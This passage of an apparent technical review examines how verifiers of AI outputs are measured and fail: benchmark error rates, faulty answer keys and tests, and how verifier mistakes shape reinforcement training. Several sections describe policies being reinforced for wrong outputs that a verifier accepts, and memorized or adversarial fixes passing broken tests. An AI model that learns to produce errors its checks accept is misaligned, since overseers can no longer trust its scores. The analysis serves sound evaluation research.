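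Zhu and colleagues used the same raters to judge two policies at successive stages of training. Tulu3.1-8B's accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 32% to 88%. The raters' FAR was between 10% and 30% at the start and between 17% and 34% at the end, so it may have risen a little or not at all. Their FAR on OLMo2-7B's answers to the competition problems did not clearly rise either, although the model's accuracy rose from 14% to 33%.

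The clearest change came when Tulu3.1-8B learned from pairs of better and worse responses. Its FAR on the grade-school problems rose from 13–28% to 18–40%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes all responses more fluent, including wrong ones, which removes clues a rater could have used.

These changes are far smaller than the differences between models. Neither policy became as accurate as the models whose errors the raters usually missed, so a sharp rise could still come later in training. But the difference between 32% and 83% comes from comparing two models, so it doesn't predict how much the FAR will change as any one policy improves.

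## What verifier benchmarks contain and what their scores leave out

Most people choose a verifier from published benchmark scores, without measurements on their own policy's outputs. The meaning of a score depends on which outputs the benchmark contains, where its errors come from and which figure its makers report.

### Six benchmarks

Two similar names, VerifyBench and VerifierBench, each refer to two different benchmarks. Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench has one correct and one wrong response to each question, while Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use the name for a set of 3,989 answers to advanced questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Yin and colleagues' VerifierBench tests verifiers that language models write as code, while Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, use the name for 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics.

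| Benchmark | Makers | Items | Share wrong | Origin of the errors | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | Pandit and colleagues | 1,860 steps in 200 solutions | 42% of steps, 79% of solutions | Natural, from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | Balanced accuracy and harmonic mean |
| VerifyBench | Li and colleagues | 3,989 answers | 55% | Natural, all from QwQ-32B | Plain accuracy |
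| AdvancedMathBench, verification set | Kong and colleagues | 888 proofs | About half, judging by verifiers' error counts | Natural, from several leading models | Harmonic mean |
| VerifierBench | Yin and colleagues | 4,993 test cases | 69% | Constructed, including deliberate attacks | Rescaled balanced accuracy |
| FinVerBench | Panda | 1,985 sets of accounts | 97.8%, or 59% in the 105 used to compare language models | Planted by a program | Detection and false-alarm rates |
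| HALLMARK | Kim and colleagues | 2,526 citations | 59% | Mostly planted, 108 from real papers | Detection and false-alarm rates |

All six benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of errors than a good policy makes. In two of them, the proportion reflects how often models erred rather than a choice by the benchmark's designers. The 55% in Li and colleagues' set is QwQ-32B's error rate on those questions, and the 79% in Hard2Verify is close to the three models' error rate on recent olympiad problems. These rates are high because the questions are hard, so they don't show how often the policy errs on its users' questions.

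Selecting which natural errors to include can also change the FAR. Kong and colleagues had a language model judge each proof several times and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. This removes blatant errors, but it would also remove any wrong proof that the model accepted every time, which is the kind a filter most needs to catch. The FAR on the remaining proofs could therefore be higher or lower than on an unselected sample.

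### Different verifiers with the same score

On Hard2Verify's steps, Claude Sonnet 4 has a balanced accuracy of 70.6%. It accepts 97.5% of correct steps but rejects only 43.7% of wrong ones, so its FAR is 56%. Many weaker verifiers reject even fewer wrong steps. GPT-4.1 accepts 98% of correct steps and rejects 14% of wrong ones, and still has a balanced accuracy of 56%.

The table pairs verifiers with almost the same headline score.

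| Benchmark | Verifier | Headline score | Correct items accepted | Wrong items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify, whole solutions | o4-mini | 83.9 | 97.6% | 70.3% |
| Hard2Verify, whole solutions | gpt-oss-120B | 83.9 | 88.1% | 79.7% |
| VerifierBench | Kimi K3 | 53.4 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| VerifierBench | GPT-5.6-sol | 52.9 | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| AdvancedMathBench, doctoral exam problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.5 | 99.5% | 41.4% |
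| AdvancedMathBench, doctoral exam problems | GPT-5.5 | 58.0 | 53.3% | 63.7% |

Suppose the Hard2Verify rates held for a policy that errs 2% of the time. Out of 10,000 solutions, o4-mini would accept about 60 of the 200 wrong ones and reject about 230 correct ones, while gpt-oss-120B would accept about 40 wrong ones and reject about 1,170 correct ones. But the benchmark has only 42 fully correct solutions, of which o4-mini rejected one and gpt-oss-120B five, so the difference in their false rejection rates could be due to chance. In the VerifierBench comparison, which rests on thousands of cases, verifiers written by Kimi K3 accepted 13.4% of the attacks and those written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted 0.8%.

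A low FAR isn't enough to recommend a verifier either. Yin and colleagues found that many generated verifiers reject every solution to their task, correct or not. Such a verifier gets a perfect score for rejecting wrong solutions on that task, which raises the average of the model that wrote it. In the records they analyzed from nine models, these verifiers caused 88% to 96% of all mistaken rejections. On tasks that involve changing software, the verifiers from 17 of the 19 models accepted no attacks, yet their overall scores ranged from −26 to 77, on a scale where a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

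The AdvancedMathBench rows come from a comparison of proof writing and proof judging. Kong and colleagues had 11 models write proofs for 31 doctoral exam problems and judge 91 existing proofs. Models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more of the invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78) but accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). The overall score is the harmonic mean of these two rates, and its correlation with proof-writing skill was only 0.21. With just 11 models, the true correlation could be moderate. But a team that picked a verifier by overall score could easily pass over the one that catches the most errors.

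Across the full set, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about conventional omissions, harmless notation or similar features that the experts didn't count as errors. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, most often because it missed an unjustified leap in the argument.

A score also depends on what counts as catching an error. Claude Sonnet 4 rejects 44% of wrong steps in Hard2Verify but 59% of solutions that contain one, because flagging any step is enough to reject a solution. When asked to find the first wrong step, it succeeds in only 26% of faulty solutions. Kong and colleagues give a rejection full credit only if its reasons match the experts', which lowers the average score for rejecting invalid proofs by 12 points. Correct reasons are needed to repair a proof, though not to filter out invalid ones.

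### What planted errors show about natural ones

When a benchmark's makers plant the errors, they know for certain which items are wrong and can control the kind and size of each error. In Panda's altered accounts, a simple rule-based verifier caught every planted mismatch between two financial statements but only 14% of inconsistencies between years. Its overall detection rate of 53% therefore depends on how many errors of each kind Panda planted, and would be different for the mix in real accounts. At the verifier's strictest setting, the size of an error made little difference to whether it was caught.

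Planting errors can also leave traces that make them easier to detect. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which looks odd in accounts otherwise stated in whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 planted errors in the comparison set, and in some of its explanations it cited the stray decimals. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model caught 79%, so its earlier FAR of zero was partly due to the way the errors were made.

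Real misstatements may be even harder to detect. Panda notes that someone who inflates revenue may also adjust costs to keep the profit margin plausible, whereas each planted error leaves one figure inconsistent with the rest. Catching planted errors shows that a verifier can make a particular check when nobody has tried to hide the problem. Missing them is more informative, because a verifier that overlooks a single inconsistent figure will probably overlook a concealed misstatement too.

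Planted errors aren't always easier to detect than natural ones, though. Kim and colleagues report that fabricated citations from real papers usually have several faulty details, while most of the citations they planted have only one. Using natural errors doesn't guarantee a realistic test either. The verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. ProcessBench is an older benchmark whose natural errors come from weaker models.

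A benchmark's correct items matter as much as its errors. The 14 language models that Panda compared raised false alarms on 0% to 100% of the 43 unaltered sets of accounts. Seven models flagged every set, altered or not, so they caught all the planted errors and had a plain accuracy of 59%, the share of altered accounts in the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, but two later models from the same developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, were among the seven that flagged every set.

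The accounts and the prompt probably caused many of these false alarms. GPT-4.1 flagged 41 of the 43 unaltered sets, and in 39 cases its arithmetic was right. In Cisco's accounts, for example, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The abbreviated accounts left out the other current assets. Panda's prompt also included an instruction to check such subtotals, which may have encouraged the mistake. The false-alarm rates could be quite different with complete accounts or another prompt.

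Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on the 43 unaltered sets of accounts, but that is weak evidence for using it where errors are rare. The 95% confidence interval for its FRR extends to 8.2%. If its FRR were that high, 2% of accounts contained errors, and it caught 79% of those errors, about five in six of its flags would be mistaken.

### HALLMARK at a realistic error rate

Few benchmark papers work out what their scores would mean at a realistic error rate. Kim and colleagues do so for HALLMARK, a benchmark for detecting fabricated citations that they released in July 2026 and later updated. The company GPTZero examined 4,841 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and found fabricated citations in 53. Another conference, ICLR, ran an automated reference checker in 2026 and reported a significant rate of false alarms.

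HALLMARK contains 14 types of false citation. The easiest to check have faults such as a document identifier that does not resolve. Others combine real authors with an invented title, and some of the hardest change only a word or two of a real title. The main comparison covers 13 independent verifiers: a simple identifier lookup and 12 language models without database access.

On the main public set, where 54% of citations are false, Gemini 2.5 Pro is right about 92% of the time when it flags a citation as false. If only 2% of citations were false, Bayes' rule gives 16% with the same error rates, which is the best result of the 13. The table applies the published error rates of six verifiers to 10,000 citations, 200 of them false.

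| Verifier | FAR | FRR | Balanced accuracy | False citations caught | Genuine citations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 5% | 71% | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9% | 15% | 88% | 181 | 1,509 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 16% | 88% | 183 | 1,578 | 10% |
| Identifier lookup | 78% | 4% | 59% | 44 | 421 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 23% | 77% | 153 | 2,234 | 6% |
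| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9% | 70% | 60% | 182 | 6,880 | 3% |

The identifier lookup and DeepSeek-V3.2 have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3.2 would give reviewers 16 times as many genuine citations to check.

Most of a verifier's flags can still be wrong when false citations are rare, even if its balanced accuracy is high. Kim and colleagues also tested a two-stage system in which their rule-based tool passes uncertain cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6. It caught 99% of false citations and flagged 3.7% of genuine ones, for a balanced accuracy of 98%. If 2% of citations were false, about 35% of its flags would be correct. Because they developed the tool alongside the benchmark, they treat the system's benchmark performance as an upper limit.

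The 2% rate may be too high for accepted papers. GPTZero found fabricated citations in about 1% of the NeurIPS papers, so even if every citation in those papers were false, only about 1% of all the citations would be. Submissions may contain more false citations, and GPTZero may have missed some. If one citation in a thousand is false, fewer than one in a hundred of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags will be correct.

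When Kim and colleagues varied the error rate from 1% to 5%, the order of the verifiers by share of flags that were correct barely changed. This follows from Bayes' rule, because changing the error rate multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by the same factor for every verifier. The order therefore depends only on each verifier's ratio of (1 − FAR) to FRR. Balanced accuracy can give a different order. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first by share of correct flags but well behind both Claude models by balanced accuracy.

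Rankings also changed less than error rates did when the prompt changed. In a test of four prompts and four models on 150 citations, changing only the wording shifted a model's FRR by 10 to 37 percentage points, while the models' ranking stayed much the same (average rank correlation 0.90).

The order can also change over time and with the age of the cited papers. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of genuine citations in May 2026 and 15% in September, although its name hadn't changed. At the May rate, it would have ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro in the table if it caught more than about 69% of false citations. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of genuine citations in the main set, which mostly cites papers from 2021 to 2023, but 76% in a set citing papers from 2024 and 2025. The rates for the two Claude models hardly changed between the sets. The order could therefore be different for a conference whose authors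 cite recent work.

The ranking of the tools also depends on what counts as a fabricated citation. Four of HALLMARK's types are citations of real works with wrong details, such as the wrong venue. If flags on these count as false accusations, the rule-based tool alone overtakes the two-stage system.

### What balanced scores are still good for

A balanced score exposes verifiers that accept or reject everything. It is also useful during development for comparing versions of a verifier on the same items with the same prompt. If one verifier has both a lower FAR and a lower FRR than another, it is better at any policy error rate, as long as these rates hold for the policy's outputs. Both Claude models have a lower FAR and a lower FRR than GPT-5.4.

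When one verifier has the lower FAR and the other the lower FRR, the choice depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose accepting a wrong output costs as much as k mistaken rejections, and e is the policy error rate. The average cost per output is then:

cost = e × k × FAR + (1 − e) × FRR

Balanced accuracy ranks verifiers by the sum of their false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR). This matches a ranking by the total harm from their mistakes only when k = (1 − e) / e, where e is the policy's error rate and k is the harm of accepting an error relative to rejecting a correct answer. At a 50% error rate k is 1, and at 2% it is 49. Someone who keeps choosing verifiers by balanced accuracy as the policy improves is therefore giving accepted errors more and more weight relative to mistaken rejections.

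In the citation example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches 88 more false citations than Gemini 2.5 Pro but also flags 1,088 more genuine ones, or about 12 for each extra catch. A conference should prefer Claude Sonnet 4.6 if missing one false citation is worse than checking 12 genuine ones.

### Testing on the data a verifier will meet

This arithmetic is useful only if the FAR and FRR were measured on the kind of output the verifier will judge. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers that judge the behavior of robot policies, often from video. In 11 of the 13 benchmarks and evaluation systems it checks, researchers had measured the verifier's error on the kind of data it was meant to judge. The two exceptions, WorldEval and WorldGym, use a vision-language model to judge videos generated by another model, and nobody had measured the judge's error on generated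 videos.

That kind of mismatch can change a verifier's measured accuracy. In tests of GE-Sim 2.0, the same verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between generated videos and recordings of the same tasks. The researchers attributed the gap to visual flaws in the generated videos, not to harder tasks. Wan and colleagues recommend that papers state which kind of behavior a verifier was tested on and report the two error rates separately, with the number of labels used to compute each.

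Eleven out of 13 is limited reassurance, because the survey covered only the kind of data, not the particular policy that produced it. A verifier tested on recordings of last year's robot policy would pass even if its job is to judge recordings of this year's. Even a closer match can quickly go out of date. Hard2Verify's errors came from three leading models of 2025, so they were the right test for a team filtering GPT-5's olympiad solutions, but a team filtering GPT-5.5's solutions would need new ones.

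## How wrong reference answers distort the count of rare errors

A few mistakes in the answer key have little effect on the error count while the policy errs often, because real errors far outnumber the correct outputs that the key marks as wrong. As real errors become rare, those mislabeled outputs make up a growing share of the counted errors.

### The same key with a better policy

Suppose a verifier has a true FAR and FRR of 10% each, and the answer key marks 1% of correct outputs as wrong but makes no other mistakes. A policy that errs half the time makes 5,000 real errors in 10,000 outputs, and the key mislabels 50 correct outputs as errors. The verifier accepts 500 of the real errors and 45 of the mislabeled outputs, so its measured FAR is 545 / 5,050, or about 11%.

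If the policy errs 2% of the time, there are only 200 real errors, but wrong answers in the key cause 98 correct outputs to be counted as errors too. The verifier accepts 20 of the real errors and 88 of the mislabeled outputs, so its measured FAR is 108 / 298, or 36%.

| Policy error rate | Real errors | Correct outputs marked wrong | Correct share of items marked wrong | Measured FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
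| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 11% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 80 | 4% | 13% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% | 17% |
| 5% | 500 | 95 | 16% | 23% |
| 2% | 200 | 98 | 33% | 36% |

The verifier is equally good in every row. In the last one, 88 of its 108 apparent false acceptances are cases where it is right and the key is wrong. If m is the share of correct outputs that the key marks as wrong, then:

measured FAR = (e × FAR + (1 − e) × m × (1 − FRR)) / (e + (1 − e) × m)

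As e approaches zero, the measured FAR approaches 1 − FRR, which is 90% here. At a 2% error rate, a perfect verifier would have a measured FAR of 33%. A verifier that misses 10% of the errors and rejects half of all correct outputs would have a measured FAR of 23%, so it would seem better at catching errors than the perfect one.

Balancing the set doesn't help. If researchers randomly draw 100 of this policy's outputs that the key marks as wrong, about 33 will be correct, and the measured FAR will still be about 36%.

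If the verifier is instead given the key and follows it, it will reject all 98 mislabeled outputs, and its measured FAR will be 20 / 298, or 7%, which is too low. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. An olympiad problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs. GPT-5 gave a general condition that also covers other pairs, such as 9 and 2, where 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini had instructions to treat the key as correct, so it rejected the right answer.

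### What audits have found

In several widely used benchmarks, auditors have found faults in far more than 1% of the items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) discusses a set of 500 programming tasks where hidden tests decide whether a model has fixed a problem in real software. Three experts reviewed each task before the set was released in 2024. OpenAI later had at least six engineers re-examine each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

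In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One suite imported a function by a name that the description didn't include, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures, so faulty tasks could account for most of them. But models don't fail every faulty task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen material from the benchmark in training. A memorized solution can pass faulty tests that reject a working original solution.

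Physics benchmarks have similar problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 250 questions, drawn from four benchmarks, on which graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. The model was clearly wrong on only 12. On 95, the model was right but the grader didn't recognize its answer. For example, one grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key expressed the same quantity as √6P/18. On the other 143, the question or the reference answer was faulty. The model wasn't necessarily right on all of these, since some faulty questions have no single right answer.

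These percentages apply to items that a model had failed, where faults are more common than in a whole benchmark. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports the same effect in image recognition, where selecting images that models misclassify also selects wrong labels. It estimates from human labels that 41% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard, one such collection, are faulty.

Answer keys may also be less reliable for harder questions, which fewer people can check. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that about 5% of items are faulty in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On most of the benchmarks it covers, label faults explain more than half of models' failures, though some failures are real. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written and vetted by mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 revision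 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The two reviews used different methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a team that switches to harder questions because its policy already solves the old ones may well get a less reliable key.

Even when the reference answer is right, a checker that is too strict can reject correct responses. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these matched the reference answer, most often despite differences in language, formatting or notation. A manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake.

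The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct, not the FRR. If nearly all of the million or so responses met the checker's format requirement and the responses it accepted were correct, the FRR was about 10%. A checker with that FRR would be a very poor reference standard for a good policy. With m at 10% and a policy error rate of 2%, five in six of the outputs marked wrong would be correct, and the verifier in the example would have a measured FAR of 76%.

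Labeling errors also spread from one dataset to the next. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as bad labels, but 16.4% of them were correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from GSM8K and another question set, MMLU-Pro, unchanged in later benchmarks built from them. Planting errors on purpose doesn't always avoid the problem. RM-Bench, which tests whether a verifier prefers the better of two responses, sometimes pairs a forcibly shortened "good" response with a detailed one that has a planted flaw, and the detailed one may still be better.

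### Wrong outputs that pass

A reference standard can also have the opposite fault and pass wrong outputs, as when an answer key accepts a right answer reached by invalid reasoning or a test suite misses a bug.

After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and some have tests that are too weak. The engineers named weak tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's human-supervised automated reviewers put the figure at 4.1%. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment on sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which an attacker that could keep trying found a fix known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of them.

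Stricter tests can accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. Grading the reasoning itself doesn't reliably prevent errors either. According to the survey, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human judgments on individual steps of mathematical solutions, are wrong.

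An error that passes the tests is probably subtle, so the verifier is likely to miss it too. This makes the measured FAR too low, whereas it would stay about right if the errors that pass were a random sample of all errors. Suppose a policy makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs and the tests pass 40 of them. The verifier accepts 30 of those 40 and 10 of the other 160. Its true FAR is 40 / 200, or 20%, but the measured FAR is 10 / 160, or about 6%. Correct outputs that the tests reject raise the measured FAR, so a reference standard with both faults can give a plausible figure.

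### Re-grading only the disagreements

Experts can save time by grading only the outputs on which the verifier and the key disagree. In the first example, at a 2% error rate, they would re-grade the 108 outputs that the key marks as wrong and the verifier accepts. They would find 20 real errors and 88 correct outputs. Removing those 88 from the error count would lower the measured FAR from 36% to 20 / 210, or 9.5%, close to the true 10%.

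The small remaining gap comes from ten correct outputs that both the key and the verifier rejected. Nobody re-grades them, so they still count as errors caught. Re-grading only the disagreements always favors the verifier, because it can show that the verifier was right where the key was wrong, but it misses the cases where both made the same mistake.

The bias is much larger when the verifier and the reference tend to make the same mistakes. In the second example, experts would find the ten errors that the tests passed and the verifier rejected. The measured FAR would fall from 6.3% to 5.9% (10 / 170), further from the true 20%. The 30 errors that both accepted would remain among nearly 9,000 accepted outputs. To estimate their number, experts would also have to grade a sample of those outputs and correct for the unequal sampling.

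When Ballon and colleagues revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which two automated judges disagreed. They traced 11 of the disagreements to wrong or incomplete reference answers and three to badly posed problems. In the remaining cases, the older judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. Because the mathematicians reviewed only disagreements, they would not have seen any correct answer that both judges rejected because the reference answer was wrong.

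Re-grading only a policy's failures creates a similar bias in its score. Ansari and colleagues dropped 86 of 202 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, and all 86 were questions GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in the audit runs. Its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but dropping 86 failed questions would by itself raise the score to about 82%, and nobody checked the questions it had passed for faults. This selection can't explain the whole finding, though, because on CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics, the auditors examined all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

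Language models can help find faulty items, but an auditor needs to know how many they miss. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of those it flagged as invalid were invalid. That figure doesn't cover the invalid questions it did not flag. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the model judges missed almost all the label errors that a human annotator found in the image set ImageNet-A.

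### Several graders

If three graders each catch every real error and independently mark 1% of correct outputs as wrong, a majority vote will mislabel only about three of 9,800 correct outputs. The measured FAR at a 2% error rate would then be 11% instead of 36%. But graders often misjudge the same outputs because the question is ambiguous or the solution is misleading. If half of each grader's mistakes fall on the same outputs, the vote will mislabel about 50, and the measured FAR will be 26%.

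SWE-bench Verified shows that three reviewers can miss a lot. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers judge each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. This keeps the engineers from copying the analysis, but all five still start from the same reference solution.

### Estimating error rates without a correct key

Latent-class models treat the truth as unknown and estimate it together with the graders' error rates. Suppose three graders judge every output. If their mistakes are independent given the truth, any agreement beyond chance comes from their responding to the truth, so the pattern of agreement can be used to estimate each grader's accuracy. The seven unknowns are the policy error rate and each grader's FAR and FRR. Three yes-or-no verdicts have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies add up to one, so there are seven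 independent frequencies from which to solve for the unknowns.

If the graders share mistakes, the standard model treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and underestimates their error rates. Zhang and Martinez tested this with repeated verdicts from the same language model, which are strongly correlated. They fitted the standard model for all 42 combinations of seven verifiers, three prompts and two sets of outputs, and compared the results with human labels. The standard model underestimated the sum of FAR and FRR every time, typically by 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the FAR contained the value from the human labels.

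Their remedy adds a parameter for the correlation between verdicts on the same output. It generally needs at least five verdicts per output and a verifier that accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones. On the balanced set, 19 of 21 intervals contained the FAR computed from the human labels, but they averaged 53 percentage points wide. On the harder set, only 12 of 21 contained it. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, which is within the range they measured, the new model still underestimated a total error rate of 25% by about 19 percentage points.

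A few trustworthy labels help more. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the human label for 10% of the outputs, the average error in the estimated share of correct outputs fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points in the settings where the verifier did better than chance. They chose the labeled outputs to match the true proportions, so the gain looks larger than it would with a random sample. At least half of the outputs in each of their two sets were wrong, but for a policy that errs 2% of the time, an error of 2.7 points would be larger than the error rate itself.

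## What happens to a verifier's errors during training

A verifier's FAR can rise during training because the policy becomes more skilled, because training reinforces the errors that the verifier accepts, or both.

### Incidental and selected errors

As a policy becomes more skilled, its errors become subtler and the verifier's FAR rises. This rise is incidental to the verifier's role in training, because the errors would become subtler even if experts graded every training output. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of weak and strong models concerns these errors. Other errors are selected, meaning that training reinforces them because the verifier accepts them.

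Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a problem. Four are correct and accepted, two are wrong but accepted, and two are wrong and rejected. The six accepted responses each earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO gives each accepted response a score of about +0.58 and each rejected one about −1.73, so it reinforces the two accepted errors as much as the correct responses.

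Selection can raise the FAR even if accepted errors don't become more common relative to correct outputs. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use as a baseline an idealized form of training that makes accepted outputs more common without changing the proportions among them. Suppose 40% of a policy's outputs are correct, 6% are wrong but accepted, and 54% are wrong and rejected, so the FAR is 10%. If training reduces the rejected outputs to 4% and the accepted ones grow in proportion, about 83% of outputs will be correct and 13% will be wrong but accepted. The FAR rises to 76%, while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong stays at 13%.

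Real training can also change the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when this share grows for a verifier that never rejects a correct output. One of the two terms in their condition is never negative and increases with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, so accepted errors can help produce more accepted errors. The reward can then rise while the policy gets worse. If the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 70% and the wrong share of accepted outputs rises from 10% to 30%, the correct share of all outputs falls from 54% to 49%.

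To distinguish errors that training selects for from incidental ones, researchers could train one copy of a policy on the verifier's verdicts and another on trusted labels, then measure the verifier's FAR on each copy's outputs when the copies are equally accurate. An incidental rise in FAR would appear in both copies, so any extra rise in the first would be due to selection.

### How verifier errors slow learning

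The best-developed theory leaves selection out. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, assume that a verifier's mistakes depend only on whether an output is correct. The learning signal is then proportional to 1 − FAR − FRR, the difference between the average rewards for correct outputs (1 − FRR) and wrong ones (FAR). GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In their model, the policy error rate e on a problem falls at this speed:

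speed = η × (1 − FAR − FRR) / σ × e² × (1 − e)²

Here η is the learning rate, and σ = √(a(1 − a)), where a is the share of outputs the verifier accepts. Errors become rarer if 1 − FAR − FRR is positive and more common if it is negative. If it is zero, training does not push the error rate either way. Rad and colleagues used artificially corrupted rewards to train a small model to write Python programs, and its accuracy switched from rising to falling at about the predicted point.

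The division by σ matters more as errors become rare. The table uses the formula to show how fast a policy learns from each of three verifiers, relative to a perfect one. All three have a balanced accuracy of 90%.

| Policy error rate | FAR 20%, FRR 0% | FAR 10%, FRR 10% | FAR 0%, FRR 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 73% | 87% |
| 50% | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| 10% | 88% | 62% | 53% |
| 2% | 89% | 35% | 27% |

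When half of the policy's outputs are wrong, the three verifiers are almost equally good for training. When only 2% are wrong, the first supports learning at more than three times the speed of the third. Most of the third verifier's rejections are then mistakes, which add variation to the rewards that is unrelated to correctness. False acceptances do more harm when most outputs are wrong, which fits a result from Gupta and Joshi's Python experiments. The policies in those experiments were still failing most problems. With 1 − FAR − FRR held at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

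In theory, a verifier's errors delay learning but don't change where it ends, as long as 1 − FAR − FRR stays positive throughout training. The policy must also already solve the problem occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce, and there must be no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Such a penalty is common in practice, and Gupta and Joshi note that it makes the policy settle at an error rate that depends on the verifier. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that FAR and FRR may drift during training, in which case the formula gives only the current direction of learning.

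### Tolerance of random errors

Experiments with random errors mostly support the theory. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained Qwen3 8B on short programming exercises and inverted all the test results for randomly chosen groups of responses. With 20% of groups inverted, the model's average score late in training was within one percentage point of its score with clean rewards, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. With 30% inverted, the average score was about two points lower. Inverting a group reverses its learning signal, so with 20% inverted, the average signal keeps 60% of its strength.

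How errors are distributed also matters. Inverting the verifier's results for 10% of individual responses reduced the final score from 0.884 to 0.863, while inverting them for 10% of whole groups made almost no difference. Each comparison used only a few runs.

Tolerance for errors also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of questions inverted, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

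In all these experiments, the verifier misjudged outputs at random. The policy couldn't learn to produce errors that the verifier would accept, so the experiments don't test whether training selects for such errors. They are good evidence that a verifier with frequent but unpredictable errors can still be useful in training.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such mistakes to a perfect verifier for arithmetic problems so they could measure its FAR and FRR at every step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B.

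Patterned false rejections behaved like random errors and mostly delayed learning, because the policy found ways to answer that the verifier didn't reject. Patterned false acceptances did more damage. In one version, the verifier accepted any answer within a set tolerance of the right one. Its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and after that almost every response earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from. With a 10% tolerance, OLMo3-7B ended at 54% accuracy, versus 94% with a perfect verifier and 87% with one that accepted half of all wrong answers at random.

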